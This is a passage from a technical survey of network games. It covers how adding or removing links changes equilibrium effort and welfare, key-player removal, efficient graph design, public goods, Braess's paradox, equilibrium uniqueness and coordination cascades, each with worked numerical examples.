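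Sun and colleagues prove that any link change has the same effect on efforts as some change in the private incentives of the agents at the ends of the changed links. In the triangle, the new link adds δx₃ = 0.2 × 5/3 = 1/3 to agent 1's best response, and the same amount to agent 3's. If we instead keep the original path and raise the private incentive θ of agents 1 and 3 from 1 to 4/3, all three agents choose 5/3, as they do in the triangle.

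The size of this equivalent incentive depends on the new efforts, but the planner can work it out from the old network. Let mᵢⱼ be the discounted number of walks from i to j, which is an entry of (I − δG)⁻¹. If j's private incentive rises by 1, i's effort rises by mᵢⱼ. On the path, m₁₁ is 1.043 and m₁₃ is 0.043. Write y for the new effort of agents 1 and 3. The link raises each one's incentive by 0.2y, so

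y = 1.304 + (1.043 + 0.043) × 0.2y,

which again gives 5/3. The effect on total effort is even simpler. Raising j's incentive by 1 raises the total by j's centrality, bⱼ, so here the total rises by 2 × 1.304 × 1/3 = 0.87.

The same method works for removing links, which acts like a tax on effort, and for any combination of additions and removals. The planner needs only the centralities of the agents whose links change and the walk counts among those agents, even if the network has thousands of other members.

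The equivalence also lets a planner compare the cost of adding a link with the cost of a subsidy. To produce the triangle's efforts with a subsidy, the planner would have to pay agents 1 and 3 a third of a unit for each unit of effort, which comes to 5/9 each, or 10/9 in total. Introducing the two agents to each other is better if it costs less than 10/9. Sun and colleagues leave the cost of links out of their model.

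Ballester and colleagues' original game also includes competition, in which each agent's effort lowers everyone else's return. For example, burglars may learn from their accomplices while competing with all other burglars for the same houses. Efforts are then proportional to centrality, and new links still raise total effort, but some agents may do less. Suppose each unit of effort lowers the marginal return to effort by 1 for everyone, including the agent who makes it, and the other numbers stay the same. Closing the path into a triangle raises total effort from 0.81 to 0.83, but agent 2's effort falls from 0.30 to 0.28.

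### Reaching a chosen level of effort

A planner might want a particular list of efforts instead of the highest total. By the best-response equation, a graph supports the list if the efforts of each agent i's neighbours add up to (xᵢ − θᵢ)/δ. Three agents can form only eight graphs, so at most eight lists are possible. For example, no graph supports a list in which all three agents choose 1.5, because each agent's neighbours would have to supply 2.5 in total, but one neighbour supplies 1.5 and two supply 3.

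The planner has more freedom if links can vary in strength. For example, a triangle whose links each have a weight of 5/6 supports an effort of 1.5 for everyone. Once the planner has fixed the target efforts, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the weights, so linear programming finds the cheapest changes if each unit of weight has a constant price, as it did for altruism weights. If all private incentives are positive and no weight is negative, weights that meet these conditions also satisfy the eigenvalue condition, so the target is the new network's only equilibrium.

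### The most valuable link

For a planner who wants to raise total effort, Sun and colleagues give the exact gain from adding a link between i and j when every θ is 1:

δ × [2(1 − δmᵢⱼ)bᵢbⱼ + δ(mᵢᵢbⱼ² + mⱼⱼbᵢ²)] / [(1 − δmᵢⱼ)² − δ²mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ].

A planner with 20 agents can evaluate this formula for every missing link in an instant. The formula for the loss from removing a link is similar, but the signs of δmᵢⱼ and of the second term in the numerator are reversed. The key link is the one whose removal lowers total effort most. On a path of four agents with δ = 0.2, it is the middle link. Removing it lowers total effort by 0.79, compared with 0.66 for either end link.

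A new link between agents i and j raises total effort by at least 2δbᵢbⱼ, where bᵢ and bⱼ are the two agents' centralities. For the link that closed the triangle, this lower bound is 0.68 and the true gain is 0.87. If the planner removes some links and adds others, total effort is sure to rise when the products bᵢbⱼ for the added links sum to more than those for the removed links. So total effort rises whenever an agent swaps one neighbour for a more central one.

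The shortcut can miss the best link because the exact gain also depends on mᵢᵢ, the discounted number of walks from agent i back to itself. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a bridge, a single link between two separate groups. The first group is a hub with seven neighbours. In the second group, agent P has the highest centrality, but agent Q has slightly more returning walks. Returning walks matter because they carry influence from the other group back across the bridge.

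| Strength of influence, δ | Neighbours of the hub | Best partner for the hub | Advantage over the other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 | Q | 0.04% |
| 0.23 | 7 | P | 2.2% |
| 0.23 | 17 | Q | 1.4% |

The best partner in the second group depends on who is at the other end of the bridge and on the exact value of δ, which a planner would have to estimate. But a planner who always chose P would lose at most 1.4% of the gain.

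The gain also rises with mᵢⱼ, so if two possible links are otherwise alike, the better one joins agents who are already indirectly connected. Sun and colleagues compare links within and between two separate rings of four agents, with δ = 0.21. Linking two opposite members of the same ring raises total effort from 13.79 to 15.47, while a link between the rings raises it to 15.42.

### Why choosing one at a time can fail

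If the planner can add two links to the rings, the best pair connects one agent to two adjacent members of the other ring and gives a total effort of 17.75. This pair does not include the best single link, so a planner who adds the best single link first and then the best second link reaches only 17.71, with every agent in one ring linked to every other agent in it.

Added links reinforce each other, because a new walk can use both. In the rings, the first bridge alone is worth 1.63, but the two bridges together are worth 3.96. A planner who evaluates links one at a time doesn't see this extra gain until they have chosen the first link.

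Removals have the opposite problem, because their effects overlap. Ballester and colleagues study which offender, whom they call the key player, the police should remove from a criminal network to reduce total crime the most. Removing agent i eliminates every walk through i, which lowers total effort by bᵢ²/mᵢᵢ when every θ is 1.

The key player, whose removal lowers total effort the most, is not always the most active agent. In one example, a single agent connects two groups of five, and the agents within each group are all linked to each other. When δ is 0.2, the connector's effort is 8.33, and removing it lowers total effort by 41.67. Some of its neighbours are more active, with efforts of 9.17, but removing one of them lowers the total by only 40.33. When δ is 0.1, long walks count for less, and the most active agents are also the key players.

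The best two agents for the planner to remove are not necessarily the two with the highest individual scores. Sun and colleagues show this on a network of ten agents with three links each, where δ = 0.2 and every agent's effort is 2.5.

| Agents removed | Reduction from removing each one alone | Sum of the two | Reduction from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 5.35 | 10.69 | 8.75 |
| 2 and 7 | 5.22 | 10.43 | 10.29 |

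Agents 1 and 6 are the two best agents to remove individually, but many of the same walks pass through both, so removing one achieves much less once the other is gone. Agents 2 and 7 share few walks and are the best pair to remove. *Influence and Connectivity in Networks* (2025) makes the same point about larger groups, which often have more influence on the rest of the network when they have fewer internal connections.

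Finding the best group of agents to remove is NP-hard, but repeatedly removing the agent whose removal has the largest effect always achieves at least 63% of the maximum. This guarantee holds because removing a group eliminates every walk that passes through at least one member, so the effects of removing different agents can overlap but not reinforce each other. The guarantee does not extend to adding links, because added links can reinforce each other.

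### The best graph for a given number of links

Suppose the planner can build a network from scratch with a fixed number of links. Four identical agents with three links can form only three shapes of graph. The table compares them for δ = 0.2 and θ = 1. In equilibrium, each agent's payoff is half the square of its effort.

| Graph | Efforts | Total effort | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1.32, 1.58, 1.58, 1.32 | 5.79 | 4.22 |
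| Star | 1.82, 1.36, 1.36, 1.36 | 5.91 | 4.44 |
| Triangle and one agent alone | 1.67, 1.67, 1.67, 1 | 6.00 | 4.67 |

The star and the triangle are nested split graphs. In such a graph, for any two agents, one is linked to all the other's neighbours (ignoring any link between the two). The path is not nested, because agent 2 is linked to agent 1 but not agent 4, while agent 3 is linked to agent 4 but not agent 1. If agent 4 moves its link from agent 3 to agent 2, the path becomes a star and total effort rises.

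The working paper *Network Design under Local Complementarities* uses moves like this to prove that, for a given number of links, the graphs with the highest total effort and the highest total payoff are nested split graphs. The published version, *Efficient networks in games with local complementarities* (Belhaj, Bervoets and Deroïan, 2016), extends the payoff result to general link costs. Depending on those costs, the best network may be complete, have a dense core and a sparse periphery, or consist of one connected group with all other agents isolated.

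This result makes the search much smaller. We can build any nested split graph by adding agents one at a time and linking each new agent either to everyone already there or to nobody. Nested split graphs with twenty agents therefore have only 2¹⁹ shapes, about half a million, so a computer can check every shape. In comparison, there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs with twenty agents. Which nested split graph is best for large networks remains an open question.

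*Designing weighted and directed networks under complementarities* (Li, 2023) allows links to differ in strength and to run in only one direction. The planner may also value extra effort less when it comes from agents who already do a lot. According to Kor, Liu and colleagues, whose model comes next, the best networks in this setting are generalised nested split graphs.

A planner may have to build a network slowly, as with roads between villages. *Sequential Network Design* (Sun, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) studies a planner who starts with no links, adds one per period and cares about the network in every period. The planner can do best by having a nested split graph at each stage, however it weighs the present against the future. A planner who cares mostly about the present always builds a quasi-complete graph. It first links a few agents to each other, then links one more agent to each of them,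 one link at a time, before starting on the next agent.

This short-sighted approach does not always lead to the best final network. With seven agents, eight links and δ = 0.01, it produces a group of four agents all linked to each other, a fifth agent linked to two of them, and two agents with no links. The graph with the highest total payoff has one agent linked to all six others and a second agent with two further links. The difference is tiny, though, as the squared efforts add up to 7.3370 in the first graph and 7.3374 in the second.

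When δ is 0.2, the quasi-complete graph is far better than that alternative, with squared efforts totalling 45.3 instead of 36.1. If influence is weak, only short walks count, and a hub with many neighbours creates the most two-step walks. If influence is strong, long walks count too, and a dense group has more of them.

These results assume identical agents. They also start from an empty graph, so they leave out the cost of removing or moving links when a planner changes an existing network. The best graph may leave some agents without links. In the four-agent example, the agent with no links has a payoff of 0.5, while an agent at the end of the path has 0.87.

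### Changing links and incentives together

A planner may be able to spend a single budget on both incentives and links. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal solved the problem for incentives alone in 2020, and *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks* (Kor, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds links. Link weights range from zero to a cap low enough that an equilibrium always exists. The planner wants to maximise total payoff, and the cost of each change is proportional to the square of its size.

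If agents start with almost no private incentive and no link reaches its limit, the best change in each link's weight is proportional to the product of the eigen-centralities of the two agents it connects. An agent's eigen-centrality is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' eigen-centralities. On the path 1–2–3, agent 2's eigen-centrality is √2 times that of agent 1 or agent 3. A planner with a small budget would therefore add about 1.4 times as much weight to each of the links 1–2 and 2–3 as to the link between agents 1 and 3, who are not linked at first.

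With a large enough budget, the best network is complete and every link is at its cap, whatever the initial network. The squared cost helps explain why the planner spreads its spending so widely. The first small change to any link costs almost nothing, so it is worth changing all of them a little. Kor and colleagues expect similar results for other costs that rise at an increasing rate. A fixed price for each introduction is not that type of cost, and a planner who paid one would have a reason to concentrate on a few links.

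Changing both links and incentives always gives a higher total payoff than changing incentives alone, but it can also increase inequality. With a moderate budget, the links of agents who are already central grow most. If the budget is very large, everyone becomes equally central and the inequality disappears.

Kor and colleagues also cover strategic substitutes, where δ is negative. The best network for a large budget then has two groups, as equal in size as possible, with every link between the groups and none within them. The planner must still decide who joins which group, and Kor and colleagues relate this choice to the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

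The result for substitutes relies on allowing efforts and incentives to be negative, which won't suit every application. Suppose two linked agents have δ = −0.5. If both have a private incentive of 1, each chooses an effort of 2/3 and their payoffs total 0.44. If the planner changes one incentive to −1, the efforts become 2 and −2, and the payoffs total 4. The planner gains by pushing neighbours in opposite directions. Negative effort could make sense if the action is raising or lowering a price, but not if it is hours of study.

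In all these models, only the planner changes the links. *Network Interventions* (Dasaratha and Shah, 2026) shows that the best mix of subsidies can be reversed if agents choose their own links.

### Planning without a map of the network

For a large population, the planner may know how likely different types of agent are to interact but not who interacts with whom. A graphon represents this knowledge as a function that gives the probability, or the strength, of a link between any two types. In *Graphon games* (2018), Parise and Ozdaglar replace the finite network with a continuum of agents who interact according to the graphon, and use the equilibrium of this game to predict behaviour on networks drawn at random from the graphon.

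Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. Any two colleagues share information with probability 0.3, and any two people from different companies do so with probability 0.1. Each person has about 400 contacts. If δ is 0.001 and θ is 1, average effort is about 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67. If joint projects raise the probability of contact between the companies to 0.2, each person has about 500 contacts, and average effort rises to about 2. The planner can predict this from the probabilities without knowing who is linked to whom, but cannot tell which two individuals would gain most from an introduction.

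In most of this research, the planner changes incentives, not links. Neuman and Tuschmann (2025), in *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, prove that the best incentives for the graphon are close to the best for a large network drawn from it, even when agents adjust their actions over time, and explicitly bound the gap. If the planner does not know the graphon either, *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating it from one observed network. In *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026), the planner instead polls agents to learn what it needs to know about how incentives spread through the network.

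## Can adding a link make the outcome worse?

In the linear-quadratic game with complements, a new link never lowers anyone's payoff, provided the game still has an equilibrium. This is not guaranteed in other games. When actions are substitutes, two newly linked agents may rely on each other and contribute less. In a road network, a new road can lead more drivers to use roads that are already slow.

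### Access and free riding

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, point out that a new link gives agents access to more of a public good but also weakens their reason to contribute to it. Welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs, can therefore be higher in a network with some links missing.

In their model, each agent chooses an effort xᵢ of zero or more and receives b(xᵢ + yᵢ) − cxᵢ, where yᵢ is the total effort of its neighbours and b is a benefit function that rises more and more slowly. Let q be the total effort at which the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, c. An agent whose neighbours supply less than q makes up the difference, and any other agent does nothing.

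Suppose the benefit is twice the square root of the total effort and each unit of effort reduces the contributor's payoff by 1, so that q = 1. In the two separate stars from the section on which graphs support an equilibrium, each centre has five leaves and only the centres contribute. Each centre earns 2 − 1 = 1 and each leaf earns 2, for a total of 22.

Linking the two centres gives each access to two units, although each would contribute only to secure one. If the second centre reconsiders first, it stops contributing, because the first centre already supplies that unit. The second centre's leaves lose their only supplier, so each contributes a unit of its own. The network now has six contributors instead of two. The second centre gains, since it benefits from six units and contributes none, but each of its leaves earns 1 instead of 2. The total falls to 20.9, and no other equilibrium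 of the new network has a higher total.

Removing the link again lowers the total further, to 20.5. The second centre loses access to the first centre's effort, but it still has five contributing leaves, so it has no reason to resume its own effort. The original outcome is once more an equilibrium, but nothing leads the agents back to it.

Other links between the two stars do no harm. The table compares the links and also includes the best-shot game with access worth 2 and a cost of 1. Each row shows the equilibrium with the highest total among those the agents could reach from the original one.

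| New link | Who contributes | Total payoff when efforts add up | Total payoff in the best-shot game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both centres | 22 | 22 |
| Leaf to leaf | Both centres | 22 | 22 |
| Centre to a leaf of the other star | Both centres | 22.8 | 22 |
| Centre to centre | One centre and the other's five leaves | 20.9 | 18 |

In a draft paper, *Public Goods in Networks*, Ghosh and Kundu (2017) prove a general version of the result in the last column. In their game, agents can choose any level of effort, but only the highest effort in an agent's neighbourhood counts. In equilibrium, each agent makes either the full effort or none, and everyone gets the same benefit, so welfare depends only on how many agents contribute. A new link can make the best equilibrium worse only if it joins two agents who contribute in that equilibrium, because any other link leaves it intact.

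When efforts add up, linking a contributor to a non-contributor is better still, because the old equilibrium survives and the non-contributor gets more of the good. A planner who knows who is contributing can avoid the harmful links by never joining two contributors, but this also rules out some links that would help. For example, two isolated agents who each contribute one unit would both gain from a link if they then split one unit of effort between them.

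### More effort is not more welfare

In the example with two stars, linking the centres raised total effort from 2 to 6 but lowered total payoff. A planner who also cares about people outside the network, as with vaccination, might still welcome the change.

Bervoets and Makihara's *Public Goods in Networks*, a later paper with the same main title as the other two, examines what determines total effort. It shows that a new link is equivalent to a fall in the amount of the good that the newly linked agents want to provide, much as a link between complements is equivalent to a subsidy. Such a fall never raises total effort when every agent already interacts with every other, but it can on other networks.

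Suppose a neighbour's effort is worth half as much to an agent as its own. A centre wants 1.75 units of effort and each of its three leaves wants 1. In equilibrium, the centre contributes 1 and each leaf contributes 0.5, for a total of 2.5. The centre then gains one-way access to an outsider, whose effort stays at 0.2 and is worth 0.1 to the centre. The centre cuts back a little, the leaves make up part of the loss, and this lets the centre cut back further. They settle with the centre at 0.6 and each leaf at 0.7. Their total rises to 2.7 because the three leaves together add 0.6, while the centre cuts 0.4.

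Bervoets and Makihara's general rule depends on how each agent's effort affects everyone else's once all have finished adjusting. If an agent's extra effort would lead the others to cut back by more than that agent added, giving that agent a new source of the good raises total effort.

### Best-shot play on random graphs

These examples add one link at a time, but Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2015), in *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games*, compare whole networks with few or many links. They study the best-shot game on large random graphs, where every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked and agents have m neighbours on average.

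Their estimate of the share of agents who invest, ρ, comes from a mean-field approximation, which treats each neighbour as investing independently with probability ρ. An agent then has mρ investing neighbours on average, and the probability that it has none is e^(−mρ). Since agents invest exactly when no neighbour does,

ρ = e^(−mρ).

The solution is about 0.43 when m is 2 and about 0.17 when m is 10. Cimini and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents. In each round, a tenth of the agents reconsidered and chose their best response. As the formula predicts, fewer agents invested on graphs with more links.

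The formula is only approximate, because neighbours' decisions are not independent. Suppose instead that nobody invests at first and the agents decide one at a time in random order, each investing unless a neighbour already has. On a large random graph, the share of investors is then ln(1 + m)/m, which is 0.55 when m is 2 and 0.24 when m is 10. These values differ from the mean-field ones, but the share again falls by more than half.

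This fall in investment raises welfare because everyone still has access to the good. If access is worth 1 and investing costs ½, the mean-field shares give an average payoff of 0.79 when m is 2 and 0.91 when m is 10. Adding many links helps in these random graphs, even though a single badly placed link can destroy a good equilibrium.

The number of investors also depends on how evenly the links are spread. Cimini and colleagues found more investors on scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many neighbours and most have few, than on random graphs with the same average number of neighbours. Agents with few neighbours are less likely to have one who invests, so more of them have to invest in the good themselves.

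### When the links are roads

New links can also do harm by causing congestion. In a routing game, the players are drivers instead of nodes, and each chooses a route through a network of roads. The travel time on a road depends on how much traffic it carries. There are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects the traffic. The traffic is in equilibrium when no driver could arrive sooner by taking another route.

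Dietrich Braess published the best-known example in 1968, and *Selfish Routing* (Roughgarden, 2002) uses it to introduce the problem of designing road networks. In his example, one unit of traffic travels from a suburb to a station through either A or B.

- The roads from the suburb to A and from B to the station are short but narrow. Each takes x hours when it carries x units of traffic.
- The roads from the suburb to B and from A to the station are long but wide. Each takes one hour however much traffic it carries.

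In equilibrium, half the drivers go each way, and everyone's journey takes ½ + 1 = 1.5 hours.

The planner now builds a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. A driver who goes from the suburb to A, across to B and on to the station uses both narrow roads, which would take ½ + ½ = 1 hour if nobody else changed route. Every driver has this incentive, so they all switch. Each narrow road then takes an hour, and the journey takes 2 hours. Nobody can save time by leaving the new route, since a driver who takes either wide road still spends an hour on it and another on a narrow one.

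The drivers cannot avoid this outcome by choosing their routes more carefully. With one unit of traffic, a narrow road never takes more than an hour, so the route across the shortcut is always at least as fast as the other two. If all the drivers agreed to ignore the shortcut, any one of them could save half an hour by breaking the agreement.

Closing the shortcut brings the journey back to 1.5 hours. In the example with two stars, removing the harmful link only made the better equilibrium possible again. Here the planner can count on the shorter journey, because each road has the same travel time in every equilibrium of a routing game.

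Whether the shortcut does harm depends on how much traffic there is.

| Units of traffic | Hours without the shortcut | Hours with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

With little traffic, the narrow roads are fast and the shortcut helps. Above two thirds of a unit of traffic, the shortcut starts to make trips slower. Above one unit, some drivers go back to the wide roads, and with two units or more nobody gains by using the shortcut, so it makes no difference.

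### How bad can it get?

In Braess's example, the shortcut makes the journey 4/3 times as long. Roughgarden shows that this is the worst possible case when every road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic and all drivers share the same start and destination. The proof uses the fact that, on such roads, total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum a dispatcher could achieve by assigning everyone a route. Any pattern of traffic that is possible after a closure was also possible before it, so closing roads cannot bring the total below that minimum. Closures therefore cannot shorten the journey by more than a factor of 4/3.

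The same argument gives higher limits for roads that slow down more sharply. The factor is at most 1.63 if travel times can rise with the square of traffic, and at most 2.15 if they can rise with the fourth power.

Closing roads cannot improve some inefficient equilibria. Suppose only two roads lead from the suburb to the station, a wide one that always takes an hour and a narrow one that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. All the drivers take the narrow road, which then takes an hour too. Sending half of them each way would cut the average to 45 minutes, but if either road were closed, everyone's journey would still take an hour.

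The damage can be greater if there is no limit on how sharply roads can slow down as traffic increases. In *Stronger Bounds on Braess's Paradox and the Maximum Latency of Selfish Routing*, Lin, Roughgarden and colleagues (2011) change the time on Braess's narrow roads from x to xᵈ. Without the shortcut, each narrow road carries half the traffic and takes almost no time when d is large, so the journey takes about one hour. With the shortcut, it still takes two hours. They prove that closing c roads can reduce the journey time by a factor of at most c + 1, so closing one road can at most halve it.

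A six-node network from Roughgarden's thesis reaches this limit with two closures. Two units of traffic travel from the start to the end via some of the nodes A, B, C and D. Roads A–C and B–D take no time, and A–end, B–C and start–D always take an hour. The other four roads take no time when they carry at most two thirds of a unit. When they carry a full unit, start–B and C–end take one hour, and start–A and D–end take two.

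| Route | Traffic with all roads open | Hours | Traffic after closing A–C and B–D | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start–A–C–end | 1 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | Closed | – |
| Start–B–D–end | 1 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | Closed | – |
| Start–A–end | 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 | ⅔ | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Start–B–C–end | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | ⅔ | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Start–D–end | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | ⅔ | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Closing the two fastest roads in the network cuts everyone's journey from three hours to one. In larger networks of the same design, closing roads shortens journeys by a larger factor, which reaches n/2 (rounded down) with n nodes. Roughgarden proves that this is the maximum.

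That limit applies only if all drivers share a start and a destination. Lin and colleagues construct networks with two pairs of starts and destinations in which closing one road shortens every driver's journey by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

### Choosing which roads to close

A planner who wants the shortest journey can search for the best choice of closures or, more simply, leave every road open. By the limits above, leaving every road open makes the journey at most 4/3 times as long as under the best choice of closures when travel times rise linearly with traffic, and at most n/2 times as long when they can rise in any way. Roughgarden proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio in either case unless P equals NP.

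The proof for linear travel times embeds Braess's network in another problem. Consider a district of one-way streets with a north and a south entrance and a north and a south exit. The problem is to decide whether there are two routes with no junction in common, one from the north entrance to the north exit and one from the south entrance to the south exit. This problem is NP-complete.

To turn it into a routing problem, let every street in the district take no time. One unit of traffic travels from a suburb on one side of the district to a station on the other. The road from the suburb to the north entrance takes an hour, and the road from the north exit to the station takes x hours. The road from the suburb to the south entrance takes x hours, and the road from the south exit to the station takes an hour.

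If the two separate routes exist, the planner can close every other street. Half the traffic then takes each route, and the journey takes 1.5 hours. But if any two such routes must meet at a junction, drivers can come in by the south entrance, switch routes at the junction and leave by the north exit. They then use both roads that get congested, as they did with Braess's shortcut, and the journey takes 2 hours. Closing enough streets to prevent the switch would leave everyone sharing a single entrance or a single exit, and the journey would still take 2 hours.

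The shortest possible journey is therefore 1.5 hours if the separate routes exist and 2 hours if they don't. An algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the shortest journey would tell the two cases apart, and so would solve an NP-complete problem. Unless P equals NP, it follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect the paradox, even when it only has to distinguish a network in which no closure helps from one in which the paradox is as severe as possible.

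With several starts and destinations, the best answer is harder to approximate. Lin and colleagues prove that, again unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for minimising the longest journey will sometimes miss the best answer by a factor exponential in the size of the network.

These are worst cases, and a planner with a short list of possible closures can avoid them. The equilibrium of any one road network is easy to compute, so the planner can test each combination of closures. If a network has relatively few routes and all of them are short, methods somewhat faster than exhaustive search can come within any chosen margin of the best journey time.

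A planner laying out a new network can rule out the paradox by making the network series-parallel, which means building it from single roads by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. Milchtaich (2006) proved that the paradox cannot occur in a series-parallel network of two-way roads between one start and one destination. Braess's network is series-parallel until the planner adds the shortcut. To keep a network series-parallel, the planner has to give up every cross-link of that kind, including those that would have helped.

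### Evidence from real roads

Roughgarden cites reports that traffic in congested cities got worse after new roads opened, but these reports do not establish that Braess's mechanism was responsible. Braess's example keeps the number of drivers fixed. A new road may also attract people who would otherwise have taken the train or stayed at home, and a closure may put some people off driving. Journeys could then get slower after an opening, or faster after a closure, even if drivers' route choices did not cause the change. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure the number of trips as well as how long they take.

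A computer model can hold the number of trips fixed, but its predictions depend on assumptions about how drivers choose their routes and how each road slows down as it fills. Only a real closure can test those predictions. Roughgarden reports that early work on choosing which roads to build either dealt with very small networks or ignored congestion, and that a 1984 survey called the problem "essentially unsolved" in practice.

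Braess's example suggests that comparing journey times before and after a closure at several levels of traffic is a sharper test than a single comparison. Closing a harmful shortcut should slow journeys when traffic is light, speed them up when it is heavier, and make little difference when the roads are so full that few drivers were using the shortcut. A general fall in the number of trips would not produce this pattern, because it would not slow journeys at quiet times.

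## Which equilibrium do agents reach after the change?

A planner who closes a road can predict the new journey times, because they are the same in every equilibrium of a routing game. In most network games, outcomes can differ between equilibria. The new graph may have several worse equilibria besides the target, and which one the agents reach then depends on how they adjust their choices. They may choose best responses, choose them with occasional mistakes, or copy neighbours who are doing well. The planner's task is simplest when the new graph has only one equilibrium.

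### Graphs with a single equilibrium

Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, study games in which agents choose a level of effort and neighbours' efforts are substitutes. In the basic version, agent i's best response is

xᵢ = max(0, 1 − δ Σⱼ xⱼ)

where the sum runs over i's neighbours and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how well a neighbour's effort replaces the agent's own. The game has exactly one equilibrium if the lowest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which is negative on any graph with a link, is smaller in size than 1/δ.

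The lowest eigenvalue measures how strongly changes in effort rebound between neighbours. Suppose four agents in a ring all make the same effort. Agents 1 and 3 then raise their effort by a small amount ε, and agents 2 and 4 lower theirs by ε. Both of agent 1's neighbours have cut back, so its best response is now 2δε above the original effort. If δ is more than ½, the gap widens with each round of responses until one pair makes all the effort. The 2 in this calculation is the absolute value of the ring's lowest eigenvalue, −2. Changes rebound less in a triangle, because three agents cannot be split into two groups with every link running between the groups.

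A new link can therefore create or remove equilibria. The table starts with a path of four agents and adds one link at a time, with δ = 0.6.

| Graph | Lowest eigenvalue | One equilibrium for any δ below | Efforts of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1–2–3–4 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0.81, 0.32, 0.32, 0.81 | 2.26 |
| Add 1–4 (a ring) | −2 | 0.50 | 1, 0, 1, 0 or 0, 1, 0, 1 or 0.45 each | 2 or 1.82 |
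| Add 1–3 as well | −1.56 | 0.64 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Add 2–4 as well | −1 | 1 | 0.36 each | 1.43 |

The first new link replaces one equilibrium with three. If the agents start from their efforts on the path and take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, agents 2 and 4 end up doing all the work. In the reverse order, agents 1 and 3 do it. The second new link makes agents 1 and 3 neighbours, so they can no longer both make a full effort, and the only equilibrium has agents 2 and 4 working. A planner who wanted agents 1 and 3 to work would link 2 and 4 instead.

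The equal split on the ring is an unstable equilibrium, so the smallest disturbance sends the agents away from it. Bramoullé and colleagues show that stability depends only on the links among agents who make some effort. An equilibrium is stable if the lowest eigenvalue of the graph of those links has magnitude less than 1/δ. If the lowest eigenvalue of the whole graph has magnitude greater than 1/δ, every stable equilibrium has at least one agent who makes no effort.

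Removing a link can also leave some agents idle. A prism consists of two triangles with each corner of one linked to a corner of the other, and its lowest eigenvalue is −2. With δ = 0.48, the only equilibrium has all six agents making an effort of 0.41. If the planner removes one side of a triangle, the lowest eigenvalue falls to about −2.22. Its absolute value now exceeds 1/δ, which is about 2.08, so every stable equilibrium has at least one idle agent.

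These effects follow a rule based on the eigenvector of the lowest eigenvalue, whose positive and negative entries divide the agents into two groups. Adding links between the groups, or cutting links inside them, never weakens the rebound. The number of links is a much poorer guide to the rebound's strength. When Bramoullé and colleagues placed 19 agents in a circle and linked each to its nearest neighbours, the rebound was strongest with 14 neighbours each and weakest with 18.

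They apply the rule to research by firms that learn from each other. Each of two regions has four firms arranged in a ring, and the planner can add four links. If every firm gets a link to the other region, the lowest eigenvalue is −3. If only two firms in each region get such links and the other two are linked to each other, the lowest eigenvalue is about −2.24. With δ = 0.4, all eight firms do research in the second network, but every stable outcome in the first leaves some firms relying on the research of others.

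Adding links never raises the highest total effort in any equilibrium, as the last column of the table illustrates. In *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, Melo (2018) uses a measure of how concave payoffs are to extend the relationship between uniqueness and the lowest eigenvalue to payoffs without a particular formula.

The guarantee does not apply when a neighbour's effort is a perfect substitute for one's own, because δ is then 1 and any graph with a link has an eigenvalue of −1 or lower. This agrees with the earlier finding that the best-shot game has a unique equilibrium only on a graph without links.

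### How far one change spreads

In the best-shot game, changing one link has only local effects if agents reconsider one at a time. Suppose the planner links two investors and one of them stops investing. The only agents who might then start are its neighbours who have no other investing neighbour. Since anyone who starts has no investing neighbours, no other investor has a new reason to stop.

Dall'Asta and colleagues prove a similar result for a planner who gets one non-investor to invest. The other agents settle into a new equilibrium, and nobody more than two links away from that agent changes their choice. On the star from the first section, with all three leaves investing, linking two leaves did not lead to the cheaper equilibrium, but paying the centre to invest does. All the leaves then stop investing, and because the centre has no investing neighbour, it continues to invest after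 the payments end.

In coordination games, where agents want to match their neighbours, one link can change everybody's behaviour. Suppose agents 1 and 2 use a new messaging app while agents 3, 4 and 5 use an old one. The links are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5. An agent gains 1.5 from each contact who shares the new app and 1 from each who shares the old one, so it prefers the new app when at least 40% of its contacts use it. Only one of agent 3's three contacts uses the new app, and none of agent 4's or agent 5's contacts do, so nobody switches.

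| Change | Agent 3's contacts on the new app | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 3 | Nobody switches |
| Add 1–4 | 1 of 3 | Nobody switches |
| Add 1–3 | 2 of 4 | 3 switches, then 4 and 5 |
| Remove 3–5 | 1 of 2 | 3 switches, then 4, then 5 |

Both additions create a second link between the two groups, but only adding 1–3 starts a cascade, because it gives agent 3 two contacts on the new app. Adding 1–4 leaves agents 3 and 4 with one such contact each, which is too few for either to switch. Removing 3–5 also starts a cascade, even though it creates no new contact, because agent 3 then has one fewer contact on the old app.

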